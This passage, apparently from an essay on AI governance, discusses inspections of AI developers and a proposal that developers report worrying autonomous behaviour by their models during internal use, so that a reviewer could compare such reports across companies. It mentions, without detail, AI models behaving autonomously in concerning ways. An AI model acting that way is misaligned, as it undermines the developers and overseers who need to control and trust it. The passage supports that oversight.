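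But a company with a large share of the world's compute can set terms for its inspectors. So far inspections have depended on the companies' consent, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers report any worrying autonomous behaviour during internal use, with the threshold deliberately set low enough to include cases that did little harm. Because there are only a few developers, one person could compare all the reports. If two developers described the same odd behaviour in the same month, the cloud companies that run both models would know that neither was a safe fallback for the other.
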